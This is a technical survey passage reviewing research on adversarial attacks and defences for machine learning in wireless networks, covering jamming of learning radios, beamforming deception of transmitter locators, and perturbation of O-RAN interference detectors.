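|---|---|---|
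| None | – | 14% |
| Controlled randomness | Knowing whether a jammed channel was otherwise good | 39% |
| Two contrasting policies | Extra training before the attack | about 52% |
| Imitation attacker | An attacker that learns in the assumed way | about 90% |

Without the knowledge listed in the table, controlled randomness reached only about 30%. The two contrasting policies also lower accuracy when nobody is jamming, to 80.5% and 71.5%, so the user should keep its original policy until an attack begins. The imitation attacker chose the same channel as the real one 82% of the time, and changing the size of its network did not affect the defence.

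The 90% result depends heavily on how the attacker behaves. An attacker that jammed one of the 16 channels at random would reduce a 95% accurate user to 95% × 15/16, or about 89%. The imitation defence therefore made the learned attacker about as harmless as a random one. Wang and colleagues didn't test an attacker that learns the channel pattern instead of the user's policy and jams one of the two good channels at random. The user couldn't predict which one, so it would lose about half of its successes and its accuracy would fall to roughly 48%.

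Before using any of these defences, the user has to know that it is under attack. A sudden drop in accuracy could also mean that the channels have started to follow a new pattern, in which case the user should retrain. Wang and colleagues found that the two contrasting policies can distinguish these cases. Accuracy with these policies fluctuated around 55% under attack, but fell almost to zero when the group simulated a new pattern by shuffling the order of the channels. The user can therefore try the contrasting policies first and switch to the imitation defence if they help. In the group's demonstration, the user switched 8,000 slots after the attack began.

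### Several users who also choose their power

With more than one user, a transmission can also fail or slow down because two users picked the same channel. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021) simulated two transmitter–receiver pairs sharing four channels whose quality varied with fading. Each transmitter either stayed silent or chose a channel and one of five power levels, for a total of 21 possible actions (4 × 5 + 1). More power helps a user's own link but adds interference for anyone else on the channel.

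Both users received the same reward, the *sum rate*, which is the sum of log₂(1 + SINR) over their two links. It measures how many bits per second the links could carry together per hertz of bandwidth. A central unit trained one neural network on data from both users and gave each user a copy. Without an attack, the sum rate was about 8.4.

The attacker could jam two channels at once, each at the users' maximum power. It couldn't measure which channels the users had chosen while it was jamming, so it spent some slots listening for the two most active ones. It listened in a quarter of slots at first and in 2.5% by the end of its initial training, but never in two consecutive slots. The study assumes that the attacker could overhear the users' data rates in the receivers' feedback even while jamming. The sum rate fell below 1.5, close to the result for an ideal attacker that always chose the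 users' channels.

Retraining the users in response to the jamming eventually made things worse. With two channels jammed and the others varying in quality, the users often did best when one transmitted and the other stayed silent. The network learned that silence could earn a high reward, because the silent user was also rewarded for the other's transmission. Both users ran copies of this network, so both ended up silent most of the time. In one run, this happened about 500,000 slots after retraining began.

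Wang and colleagues used the unstable period before the collapse to build a defence. The central unit saved 72 versions of the network during retraining and selected the eight whose patterns of moving between channels differed most. The users then rotated through these, switching every 90,000 slots, which gave each version too little time to collapse and made it hard for the attacker to learn any of them. The average sum rate recovered to more than 5, which was about 60% of its original level and higher than the users achieved against an attacker that picked channels at random.

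The 2020 defence with two contrasting policies didn't carry over directly, because two very different policies might not both find channels with a high SINR. In *DRL-Based Maximization of the Sum Cross-Layer Achievable Rate for Networks Under Jamming*, Basit, Rahim and colleagues (2025) simulated a simpler multi-user network with only one learner, which learned to avoid both jamming and the transmissions of users with preset schedules. Because the other users weren't learning, there was less risk of several learners reinforcing one another's mistakes.

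### Who learns faster

The user knows that a transmission failed but not why, while the attacker sees only some of the channels and has to infer the user's policy. Each can mislead the other, the attacker with false failures and the user with choices that it won't repeat. In one run of the 2021 simulation, the attacker's own network collapsed and the attacker hardly ever chose the users' channels.

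In that study, the attacker adapted much faster than the users. Its initial training took 20,000 slots, or 10 seconds if a slot lasts 0.5 milliseconds, as in much of mid-band 5G. The users' sum rate did not rise sharply until about 2.35 million slots after the attack began, or nearly 20 minutes at the same slot length. However, the attacker had an early advantage because the users had stopped learning before it arrived and did not resume until 50,000 slots afterward.

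Several attackers can learn faster than one. Dong, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Attacks for Multi-Channel Communications*, explain that a single agent's options grow quickly as it attacks more channels. With 15 channels and five power levels, it has 75 ways to jam one channel and about 32 million (75⁴) ways to jam four. Four separate agents would each have only 75 options to learn. In a simulation with five channels, a team of jammers succeeded 79.1% of the time against a sender that used the channels in order, compared with 72.5% for a single agent that could attack several channels. The senders in these tests followed fixed rules and did not adapt to the jamming.

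An attacker also learns more slowly if it misreads the user's feedback. The 2020 and 2021 studies assume it reads that feedback correctly. In *Linear Jamming Bandits*, Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues (2024) simulated a jammer that misread 5–15% of a 5G phone's reports on whether data had arrived. A strong jammer did almost as well as one with perfect information. A weaker one overestimated its success and did less damage the more reports it misread. For example, if jamming causes 2% of transmissions to fail and the jammer misreads 10% of reports, it will record failures for 11.6% of transmissions, and more than four fifths of those failures will be false.

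### Simulations and radio tests since 2025

Recent simulations support the idea that learning users can avoid jammers that don't learn. *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) models a jammer that has 100 times the transmitter's power and attacks only when it detects a signal above a threshold. The transmitter learned by trial and error to keep its power just low enough to avoid detection. It averaged about 1.8 bits per second per hertz, compared with 0.02 for a transmitter that always used full power. When the signal reaching the jammer doubled in strength, the transmitter soon lowered its power again. But this jammer set its threshold by a fixed rule, and one that learned might have become more sensitive. Sagduyu and colleagues warn that policies trained against jammers that ignore the transmitter's actions fail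 against jammers that adapt.

In *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026), the jammer predicts a drone's next channel from its previous moves. The drone learns to hop among 16 channels completely at random, so the jammer can't predict where it will go next. This works well when all the channels are usable. In the 2020 simulation, where only two of the 16 were good, random hopping would succeed at most an eighth of the time. Spectrum sharing is needed because free channels are scarce, and that scarcity makes random hopping a much less useful defence.

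Two simulations of 5G resource allocation tested how long the damage lasts. In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, the reward of a base station with 11 resource blocks took between 1,038 and 2,086 slots to return to normal after 10,000 slots of learned jamming. Much of that delay comes from measuring recovery with an average over the previous 1,000 slots, because even an instant recovery could take about 1,000 slots to show up fully. In the slowest case, relearning probably took about 1,100 slots, or a quarter of a second at that study's slot length.

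In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) gave a base station 11 resource blocks to divide among three services and let the attacker jam up to five. The attacker learned to spare mobile broadband, which would have used all five, and to disrupt the other two services, which needed only four between them. The base station's reward fell sharply under attack and returned to normal some time after the jamming stopped. This supports the 2020 finding that false failures do harm, and suggests that the harm need not be permanent. But the attacker trained against a base station with a fixed policy, so the study doesn't show which side would win if both kept adapting.

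Tests with radio equipment have covered parts of this contest. *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi, 2026) used simulation and over-the-air recordings to test several radars that learned to share 100 MHz with other users. It reports low collision rates, but the tests included no attacker. *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* (2025) put a jammer on the air in a small open radio access network, but the jammer timed its transmissions using data from the network's own analytics service, not through reinforcement learning. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (2026) used commercial 5G test equipment, with random noise from a channel emulator in place of a jammer. None of the three tested a learning jammer against a learning user, so they neither confirm nor contradict the fall to 14% accuracy in the 2020 simulation.

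## Misleading the systems that locate unauthorised transmitters

Anyone who jams a channel, or stays on it after being ordered to leave, sends out a signal that nearby sensors can measure and trace. Several research groups have proposed neural networks that estimate a transmitter's position from such measurements. In simulation, a transmitter with several antennas can mislead one of these networks by controlling how much power it sends in each direction.

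### Why sharing needs enforcement

A SAS can withdraw permission to use a CBRS channel, but it can't switch off a radio that ignores the instruction or never registered. In *Privacy-aware Deep Learning based Localization of Spectrum Violators* (2023), Ezemaduka and Abouzeid of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute call users who transmit without permission "spectrum violators". They describe the FCC Enforcement Bureau's current manual enforcement as slow and expensive.

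A proposed design automates the search for violators with sensors that report to the SAS. Violators matter most while a radar is active, when the sensors also record the radar's signal. CBRS rules forbid an ESC to disclose a radar's position, so a neural network at each sensor removes the radar's signal from a spectrogram before the sensor sends it. Another network, at the SAS, combines the spectrograms from ten sensors into a map of the violators.

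In a simulated area of 1,280 by 1,280 metres with up to three violators, the average error in locating them was 14 metres. It was 8 metres when the SAS received perfect spectrograms of the violators alone. Both figures are for signals 100,000 times as strong as the noise and exclude violators that the network missed.

The SAS could then compare the map with its list of registered base stations. A false position would hide the violator, and one near a registered base station could also throw suspicion on an operator who had obeyed the rules.

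Ezemaduka and Abouzeid's *Spec-GNN* (2025) has as a central concern the avoidance of wrongful accusations where newcomers may transmit alongside the incumbent within power limits. Excessive interference at the incumbent may mean that a user exceeded a limit, but unexpected noise can also cause it. Their neural network uses sensor readings to identify which users, if any, are to blame. In realistic simulated cases, it was about 95% accurate, with a rate of wrongful accusations as low as 3%.

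### From power readings to a position

Many locating systems use only the power that each sensor receives. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the power to a quarter. If sensor A receives four times as much power as sensor B, the transmitter is half as far from A as from B, even if nobody knows how strongly it is transmitting. This places the transmitter on a circle, and readings from more sensors narrow this to a point.

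Buildings and reflections break this simple rule, so newer systems learn from examples. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Learning-based Localization* (Mitchell, Smith and colleagues, 2023) represents the readings as an image of the area. Each pixel's brightness gives the power received by a sensor at that spot, and pixels without a sensor are black. A convolutional network turns this into a second image, whose brightest pixel is the estimated position. On recordings of a handheld radio moving around a 4-square-kilometre area of a university campus, the median error was 38 metres.

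*DeepTxFinder*, by Zubow, Bayhan and colleagues, uses several neural networks, each for a different number of transmitters. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid based the model they attacked on this design but trained only one network, which outputs the coordinates of a single transmitter.

### Choosing the beam

The circle argument relies on the transmitter sending equal power in every direction, but a transmitter with an antenna array can vary its power by direction. Its antennas all send the same signal, each with its own strength and phase, so the waves reinforce one another in some directions and cancel in others. Transmitters normally use this technique, called *beamforming*, to aim a signal at a receiver.

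Suppose a violator is 20 metres from sensor A and 40 metres from sensor B. With an ordinary antenna, A would receive four times as much power as B. To appear 40 metres from A and 20 metres from B, the violator has to reverse that ratio by sending 16 times as much power towards B as towards A.

Wang (2013), in *Wireless Network Physical Layer Security with Smart Antenna*, analysed this kind of deception without neural networks. Wang's attacker picks a false position and looks for a beam that gives every sensor the reading it would get from an ordinary transmitter there, within normal random variation. A system that relies on received power alone can't tell such a beam from an ordinary transmitter at the false position. In Wang's simulations, two existing detectors of location attacks flagged these beams hardly more often than they flagged genuine readings.

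Ezemaduka and Abouzeid, in *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization*, a 2025 conference paper, don't require a perfect match. Their violator only has to make one particular neural network give a wrong answer. The power that sensor *i* receives is

*r*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ(*w*) / *d*ᵢ² + *n*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the distance to the sensor, *n*ᵢ is noise, and *w* lists the strength and phase of each antenna. The gain *g*ᵢ(*w*) measures how strongly the beam points towards that sensor. A single choice of *w* therefore affects all the readings at once.

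The violator looks for the *w* that maximises the distance between its true position and the network's estimate of that position. It can't exceed its maximum transmit power, and its own receiver must still get a usable signal.

The search starts from an initial *w* and follows the network's gradient towards a larger error for up to 200 steps, scaling the settings down whenever they exceed the power limit. It penalises any *w* that makes the signal at the violator's own receiver too weak. The penalty's weight grows by half at each step, so after 20 steps it is more than 3,000 times its original value.

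To do all this, the attacker must know the network's internal weights, the position of every sensor and how much the signal weakens on the way to each one. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid suggest that an attacker without the weights could train a surrogate model, but they leave testing this to future work.

### Results in the simulated area

The simulation divided a square of 100 by 100 metres into one-metre cells and placed the sensors, one violator and the violator's receiver in random cells. Signals weakened with the square of distance, and the simulation included random noise but no walls or reflections. The network learned from 10,000 simulated cases with transmit powers of about 1 to 3 milliwatts and varying numbers of sensors.

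In the standard test, the violator had 16 antennas in a circle and needed a signal 100 times as strong as the noise at its receiver. The sensor density was 10%, which presumably means that 1,000 of the 10,000 cells had sensors. The attack made the location error up to five times as large as it was without an attack. With 128 antennas, the error rose more than tenfold.

The size of the area limits how many metres of error these multiples can represent. No two points in the square are more than 141 metres apart, so if the network's estimates stayed inside it, a tenfold increase implies a normal error of no more than about 14 metres. If the normal error were 8 metres, a fivefold increase would bring it to 40 metres, about the same as the 38-metre average error from always guessing the centre of the square.

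For these results, Ezemaduka and Abouzeid counted only runs in which the search settled on a solution, because the violator's requirements for its own link can be impossible to meet. The results therefore show how much damage the attack does when it works, but not how often it works.

The study also lacks a comparison with a beam chosen at random or aimed at the violator's receiver. Either beam would break the assumption of equal power in all directions, so it isn't clear how much of the increase depends on knowing the network.

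The stronger the signal a violator needs at its own receiver, the less freedom it has to fake its location. When the signal had to be only about three times as strong as the noise, the violator could use most of its 128-antenna array's gain to imitate a transmitter elsewhere. When the signal had to be 100,000 times as strong as the noise, the violator had to aim more of its power at the receiver. In some runs with strict signal requirements, the false position also lay in the receiver's direction, which could lead investigators to the receiver. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid suggest that the search for a false position should also avoid places near the receiver.

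### Control of the whole transmission

An attacker who adds a perturbation to someone else's signal has to match its timing and usually keeps the perturbation weak to avoid notice. A violator has neither problem because it transmits its own signal. It can calculate the beam in advance and keep using it until something moves. It also needs no compromised sensors, so a defence that looks for them won't find any.

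With 16 antennas, the violator can set only 16 strengths and phases to influence perhaps 1,000 readings. It also can't independently control the power reaching sensors in the same direction, as Wang pointed out. If one is 10 metres away and another is 20 metres away, the nearer one receives four times as much power in open space, whatever beam the violator uses.

Huang, Gönültaş and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep-Learning-Based Off-Device Wireless Positioning Systems*, studied a transmitter that alters its own signal for a different reason: to stop the network from tracking a phone's user. The phone has one antenna, so it can't shape a beam. Instead, it passes its whole transmission through a short filter, which looks to the base station like part of the radio channel. The base station can still decode the data, but a neural network that works out positions from the channel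 gets them wrong.

Huang and colleagues applied these filters to real channel measurements, including 22,128 from a suburban area served by a 64-antenna base station. Without a filter, the mean location error was 23 metres and the median was 4 metres. A random filter with eight coefficients, which requires no knowledge of the network, raised the mean to 68 metres and the median to 24 metres.

In a laboratory space of 4.2 by 2.9 metres, a random filter raised the mean positioning error from 8 to 63 centimetres. A filter designed with full knowledge of the network and the channel added only another 5 or 6 centimetres. The estimated data rate fell slightly, from 3.27 to about 3 bits per subcarrier. But the filters couldn't hide the phone's general area. Outdoors, the large-scale pattern of estimated positions stayed fairly accurate even under the strongest attack.

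### More sensors, better placement and retraining

Ezemaduka and Abouzeid tested no dedicated defence against the beamforming attack, but they varied the number of sensors. A violator with eight antennas caused less error as sensor density rose towards 100%, while the error without an attack hardly changed above 10%. Even at full density, the attack could triple the error. They note that dense networks are expensive and call for other ways to make the locating system more robust.

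Wang's earlier results show how quickly a perfect match becomes harder to find as sensors are added. The attacker was 50 metres from the false position, and the sensors were placed at random in a 200-metre square. The table shows how many of the 200 sensor layouts allowed Wang's search to find a beam that matched every reading to within 2 dB.

| Sensors | 6 antennas | 8 antennas | 10 antennas | 12 antennas |
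|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 129 | 171 | 180 |
| 5 | 10 | 105 | 148 | 165 |
| 6 | 0 | 55 | 110 | 134 |
| 7 | 0 | 15 | 81 | 97 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 43 | 74 |

The 2025 simulation had far more sensors than antennas, so the readings under attack probably did not match an ordinary transmitter at any position in the area. The neural network returned a position anyway. A system could calculate what the sensors should read if that position were right and raise an alarm if the real readings were too different. This check might catch many of the beams that fool the network, but it would not catch Wang's perfect matches.

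With a sensor in every cell of the simulated area, an even simpler method might work, which is to search near the sensor with the strongest reading. Power in any direction is greatest close to the transmitter, so that sensor should be near the violator. The threefold error therefore seems to reflect a weakness in the trained network rather than a lack of information. In a real city, walls and reflections would make the strongest reading a less reliable guide.

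Placement can help when sensors are scarce. Wang recommends arranging sensors in pairs so that the line through each pair extends across places where an attacker could easily hide, such as a public car park, because sensors in the same direction from the attacker receive the same gain. Extra sensors around a sensitive location also make it harder for a distant attacker to imitate a transmitter there.

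Retraining has had mixed results against related attacks. Mitchell and colleagues retrained their network on manipulated readings. Retraining reduced the median error by an average of 65% when an attacker changed 10–50% of the readings by the largest amount tested, but it made little difference when the attacker changed all of them. A beam also changes all the readings, although it can't set each one freely. Huang and colleagues retrained their network on randomly filtered signals, which reduced the damage from attacks but made position estimates less accurate when there was no attack.

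Huang and colleagues expected systems with several receivers to be harder to fool, but suggested that beamforming might get around them. They thought adding cameras or radar would probably defeat such attacks. Wang proposes moving sensors, because an attacker who doesn't know where the sensors are can't work out the right beam. The 2025 attack should have the same difficulty, since it needs every sensor's position, but Ezemaduka and Abouzeid assumed that the violator knew all the positions.

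## Interference detectors on 5G testbeds and the defences tried on them

Like most of the attacks described so far, the beamforming attack on locating systems exists only in simulation. Two studies have attacked neural networks that help to run small working mobile networks, in which a physical jammer disturbs real transmissions. Both testbeds follow the open radio access network (O-RAN) design.

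A radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones by radio. Traditionally, one vendor supplies it as a closed system. O-RAN splits the base station into separate units with standard interfaces between them, so an operator can buy each unit from a different company. It also adds a controller that adjusts the network on a timescale of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The controller runs xApps, third-party applications for tasks such as detecting interference or moving phones between cells. According to *Understanding O-RAN* (2022), all xApps can query a shared database of network measurements.

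In both studies, the attacker is a malicious xApp that alters measurements after they reach the shared database. The experiments therefore test attacks through the network's open software rather than perturbations sent over the open radio channel.

A malicious xApp avoids the four difficulties that a radio attacker faces, because it can read the classifier's exact input, see its exact decisions and change any stored value. But it is also easier to block, because an operator can deny a program write access to a database but can't keep a transmitter's signal from reaching an antenna.

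Research on O-RAN has concentrated on software. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) mapped 35 experimental papers, of which 25 concern the controller and its xApps and none concerns the air link. They attribute the imbalance partly to open-source software, which makes the controller easy to experiment on.

### Softened outputs from a teacher network

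The main defence in the first testbed study, defensive distillation, had already appeared in a 2022 simulation. In *Mitigating Attacks on Artificial Intelligence-based Spectrum Sensing for Cellular Network Signals*, Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues trained a network to label every pixel of a spectrogram as LTE (4G), 5G or noise. They generated signals in MATLAB that were at least 10,000 times as strong as the noise. Without an attack, the network labelled 96.7% of pixels correctly.

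Distillation trains two networks, one after the other. The first, the teacher, learns from ordinary labels. It gives each class *i* a score *z*ᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Raising the temperature *T* makes the probabilities more even. If the teacher gives "5G" a score of 4 and "noise" a score of 0, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 60% and 40% at a temperature of 10.

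The second network, the student, learns from both these softened probabilities and the ordinary labels, and the operator deploys the student. Unlike the labels, the softened probabilities indicate how close each example is to the other classes. Training on them should make the student's output change more gradually as its input changes, so a gradient-based attack has smaller gradients to use.

Catak and colleagues tested three such attacks. The one-step gradient sign method had almost no effect on the network, which still labelled over 99.8% of pixels correctly. Two methods that take many small steps did more damage. The table gives the share of pixels each network labelled correctly when the attack could change each pixel's value (0 to 255) by up to the stated limit.

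| Attack | Limit | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 64 | 86.0% | 93.9% |
| Projected gradient descent | 64 | 92.0% | 94.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 128 | 81.8% | 88.3% |
| Projected gradient descent | 128 | 84.6% | 90.4% |

Distillation prevented between about a third and just over half of the errors. But the perturbations were very large, up to a quarter or half of the full pixel range, and some of the other figures look wrong. At a perturbation limit of 13, the published results for the two networks are identical to six decimal places, which is hardly possible for networks trained separately. Accuracy is also higher under weak attacks than with no attack. One explanation is that the group compared the attacked output with the network's own earlier output instead of the true labels.

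### A jammer, a phone and a malicious xApp

Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, built a testbed from software-defined radios, with one base station, one device acting as a phone, and a jammer. Their xApp uses spectrograms to detect jamming of the phone's signal. Spectrum sharing requires detecting whether a channel is free, which is a different but similar task. SenseORAN, one of the CBRS radar detectors, is also an xApp that reads spectrograms.

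One version of the xApp reads a spectrogram covering 10 milliseconds. The other reads four performance metrics: the SINR, the data rate, the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and the modulation and coding setting, which determines how much data the phone packs into its signal. Without an attack, the spectrogram version was right 98% of the time and the metrics version 97.9%.

When the xApp detects jamming, the base station adapts the modulation and coding to the conditions. Otherwise, it uses the fastest setting. The attacker aims to hide the jammer so that the phone keeps sending data faster than the jammed channel can carry.

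The malicious xApp's attack assumed full knowledge of the classifier. By changing each stored value by at most 0.1, it cut the accuracy of the spectrogram version to 0% and that of the metrics version to 3.7%. Half of the spectrograms were recorded without a jammer, so a classifier that always output "no interference" would still be right about those. The 0% must therefore mean that the attack also caused false alarms or that the group counted only jammed recordings.

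Distillation restored accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for metrics. Chiejina and colleagues also sent data from the phone for three minutes, with the jammer on for the second half. In their curves, the attack clearly reduced throughput and increased block errors, and distillation brought both close to their levels without an attack.

The one-step attack reduced throughput slightly more than a five-step attack, apparently because the extra steps took too long to alter the newest data before the xApp read it. A full cycle, from collecting measurements to adjusting the base station, took 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 with metrics. The metrics version may respond to a new jammer more slowly than the 56 milliseconds suggests, because it combines 15 readings taken 0.5 to 1 second apart, so its input covers at least seven seconds.

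The jammer was deliberately strong, and Chiejina and colleagues note that detecting a weaker one needs more work. They also don't say whether the attacker recalculated its perturbations for the distilled network, as an attacker with full knowledge would. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had shown by 2017 that a more carefully designed attack could defeat defensive distillation on images, so the near-complete recovery on the testbed may depend on the group's choice of two simple attacks.

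### A copied model and one reusable perturbation

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar testbed to study a malicious xApp that doesn't know the classifier's design or weights and sees only the stored data and the target xApp's decisions. The attacker trains a surrogate on 3,000 spectrograms, each labelled with the target's decision. Unlike ACKs, these labels are exact. The study's whole data set held 3,000 spectrograms, so the surrogate and the target probably learned from some of the same recordings, which would make the target easier to copy.

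Calculating a new perturbation for every spectrogram was too slow. Even the one-step method took 1.4 seconds when the surrogate was MobileNet, a compact image network, and 4 seconds when it was the larger DenseNet. The attacker would have missed 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNet and 87.5% with DenseNet, which implies that a new spectrogram arrived about every half second.

A reusable, or universal, perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker prepares it in advance and adds the same pattern to every spectrogram. An algorithm finds the pattern by going through recorded examples and adjusting it whenever it fails to change the surrogate's output, while keeping it within a size limit.

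The new perturbations in the table could change each pixel value by up to 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the reusable ones by up to 0.5. The reusable ones were still slightly smaller on average. With surrogates of a different design from the target's, they changed values by about 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the new ones.

| Surrogate | Target's decisions copied correctly | Target's accuracy, new perturbations | Target's accuracy, reusable perturbation |
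|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |

With DenseNet as the surrogate, the reusable pattern pushed the target's accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing. The result was within 1.5 percentage points of that achieved using a surrogate with the target's own design. Gajjar and colleagues also found that their attack needed a limit only 0.09 higher than the full-knowledge attack of 2024 for a similar effect.

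A surrogate's accuracy in copying the target was a poor predictor of how much damage it could do. ResNet copied nearly every decision but produced the weakest reusable pattern. Even a single-layer network that was wrong more than a third of the time produced a stronger one. An attacker might therefore have to try several designs to find the one that works best.

On the working network, a reusable pattern made with MobileNet caused the xApp to miss the jammer. Throughput fell and block errors rose, though the group published both only as curves. Newly computed perturbations did less harm because they often came too late, and the xApp made correct decisions in between.

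Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp, an O-RAN application that works on timescales above one second. The rApp saves power by switching off cells when few people are using them, and the attacker tried to make it choose one particular wrong action. At the highest limit, a reusable pattern made with MobileNet succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 78.6% for a pattern made with a surrogate that had the target's design. In a network emulator, the attack switched off two of six cells at a busy time, and throughput dropped as their users crowded onto the other four.

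### Distillation against adversarial training

Gajjar and colleagues tested their attack against distillation and adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples with their correct labels to the training data. They chose these two because, unlike randomised smoothing, neither slows the classifier down in use.

Neither distillation nor adversarial training stopped the black-box attack. To succeed, the attacker had to increase the average change per value by only 0.05 against a distilled classifier and by 0.16 against an adversarially trained one. Gajjar and colleagues think distillation failed because the surrogate had copied the distilled classifier's decision boundaries. The attacker follows the surrogate's gradient, so weakening the distilled classifier's own gradient gives little protection.

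This reverses the ranking from 2024, when adversarial training barely helped the spectrogram classifier and distillation nearly restored its accuracy. The earlier test put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because Chiejina and colleagues trained with perturbations at a single limit of 0.02 and then attacked at limits of up to 0.1. Gajjar and colleagues used seven limits from 0.02 to 0.5 and added 10,500 perturbed spectrograms to 1,500 clean ones. They also produced the training perturbations with the same surrogate that the attacker used, which probably favoured the defence.

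A real defender would have to guess the attacker's method. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) warns that a model can adapt too closely to the attacks in its training data and become less robust to new ones. This happened to the modulation classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on gradient-sign perturbations when it faced DeepFool. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* also warns that the extra computation may be too much for some network equipment.

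Forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation can still be worthwhile. Attacks beat adversarial training only when the average change per value reached 0.35, more than a third of the full range. An operator who compared such a spectrogram with ordinary ones would probably notice the difference, even if a classifier did not flag it as unusual.

### Who can write to the database

A stronger classifier doesn't help if the attacker replaces its input. A malicious xApp with write access might overwrite a jammed spectrogram with one from before the jamming. This attack would need no surrogate model or perturbation, and even a perfect classifier would miss the jamming. *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) lists replayed data among the risks to machine learning in O-RAN, but neither testbed study tried replaying data.

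Limiting write access would block both kinds of attack. An interference detector has to read spectrograms, but only the component that produces them has to write them. *Securing 5G OpenRAN with a Scalable Authorization Framework for xApps* (2022) describes how, without such controls, a malicious xApp could read information meant for others and send commands to the base station while posing as another xApp. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) proposes giving each xApp only the access it needs, checking its identity throughout its life and isolating xApps from one another.

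O-RAN's security requirements already cover much of this. Gajjar and colleagues explain that an xApp must present a certificate before it can use the shared database, and that the operator can restrict its access by role. The attack in their study therefore depends on a failure, such as an operator granting write access when read access would do, or an approved xApp containing hidden code that activates later. Most controllers don't monitor how xApps behave after installation.

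Access rules are weakest when the fault is inside the xApp that makes the decision. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) describes a growing market in pre-trained xApp policies, which operators buy because training their own costs too much. A policy with a hidden trigger would already have permission to read its data and control the network.

Read access alone can also help an attacker. The jammer in *Jamming Smarter, Not Harder* relied on an outside subscriber who could read the network's analytics but not change the network. This attack combined the two kinds of openness by using information from the software to guide jamming over the air. *ZT-RIC* (2024) proposes hiding the stored data from malicious xApps while letting trusted ones use it within the controller's one-second limit.

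### Checking the stored data

Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the database for unusual values, though they didn't test this. A digital signature on each spectrogram could reveal later changes, and a signed timestamp could expose a replay. Neither would help if an authorised source sent data that was already false.

In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) simulated a network where different companies run different cells. A dishonest operator falsifies its cell's performance reports so that the controller sends it more phones, which increases the operator's revenue. On average, the cell received 248.5% more phones than it should have.

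The MARRS detector learns what honest reports look like. For each cell, one neural network compresses a series of recent reports into a summary. A second network combines this summary with the average of the other cells' summaries and tries to reconstruct the original reports. A large error suggests that the cell's reports don't fit its usual behaviour or conditions in the rest of the network. MARRS classified reports with 99.2% accuracy.

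The comparison with other cells is similar to a fusion centre's comparison of sensors, and it might have similar weaknesses if several cells cooperated. MARRS also checks performance reports rather than spectrograms. A replayed spectrogram would look normal by itself, so a check would have to compare it with something else, such as the error rate at the same moment.

### Detectors that retrain themselves

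A jamming detector can become less accurate as conditions change, even without an attack on its data. Rahman, Hossen and colleagues (2025), in *SAJD*, built one that labels new data, retrains itself and installs the updated model without interrupting service. They tested it on an O-RAN testbed under 12 combinations of noise and interference over 12 minutes. Their graphs show that its accuracy stayed high throughout, while a detector trained only once became much less accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

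The system bases its labels on the phone's signal-to-noise ratio. It smooths the readings, takes them in batches of 30, and calculates the average change from one reading to the next. If the average change passes a threshold, it fits two bell curves to the readings to sort them into "interference" and "no interference".

That average depends only on the first and last readings in the batch, because the readings in between cancel out. For readings of 20, 5, 5 and 20, the changes are −15, 0 and +15, which average zero. A jammer that switched on and off within one batch could therefore leave the average near zero, and the system might learn nothing from the jamming.

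Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their system, SAJD, may be vulnerable to poisoned data. SAJD takes its labels from the same radio measurements as its training data, so a transmission during retraining could corrupt both, whereas the labels apparently stayed correct in the 2019 poisoning experiment. SAJD also stores its labelled data in a database, where a malicious application with write access could alter it directly.

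One general defence against poisoning splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and uses the most common answer, so that a few poisoned samples affect only a few models. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, tested this on photographs, with a fifth of the training data poisoned. Using more parts made the combined model harder to mislead but less accurate, because each model had less data to learn from. They settled on 15 parts, which kept accuracy above 80%, and noted that studies of such defences generally omit their energy use. The method relies on most parts staying largely clean, which an operator couldn't assume if a jammer transmitted throughout the retraining period.
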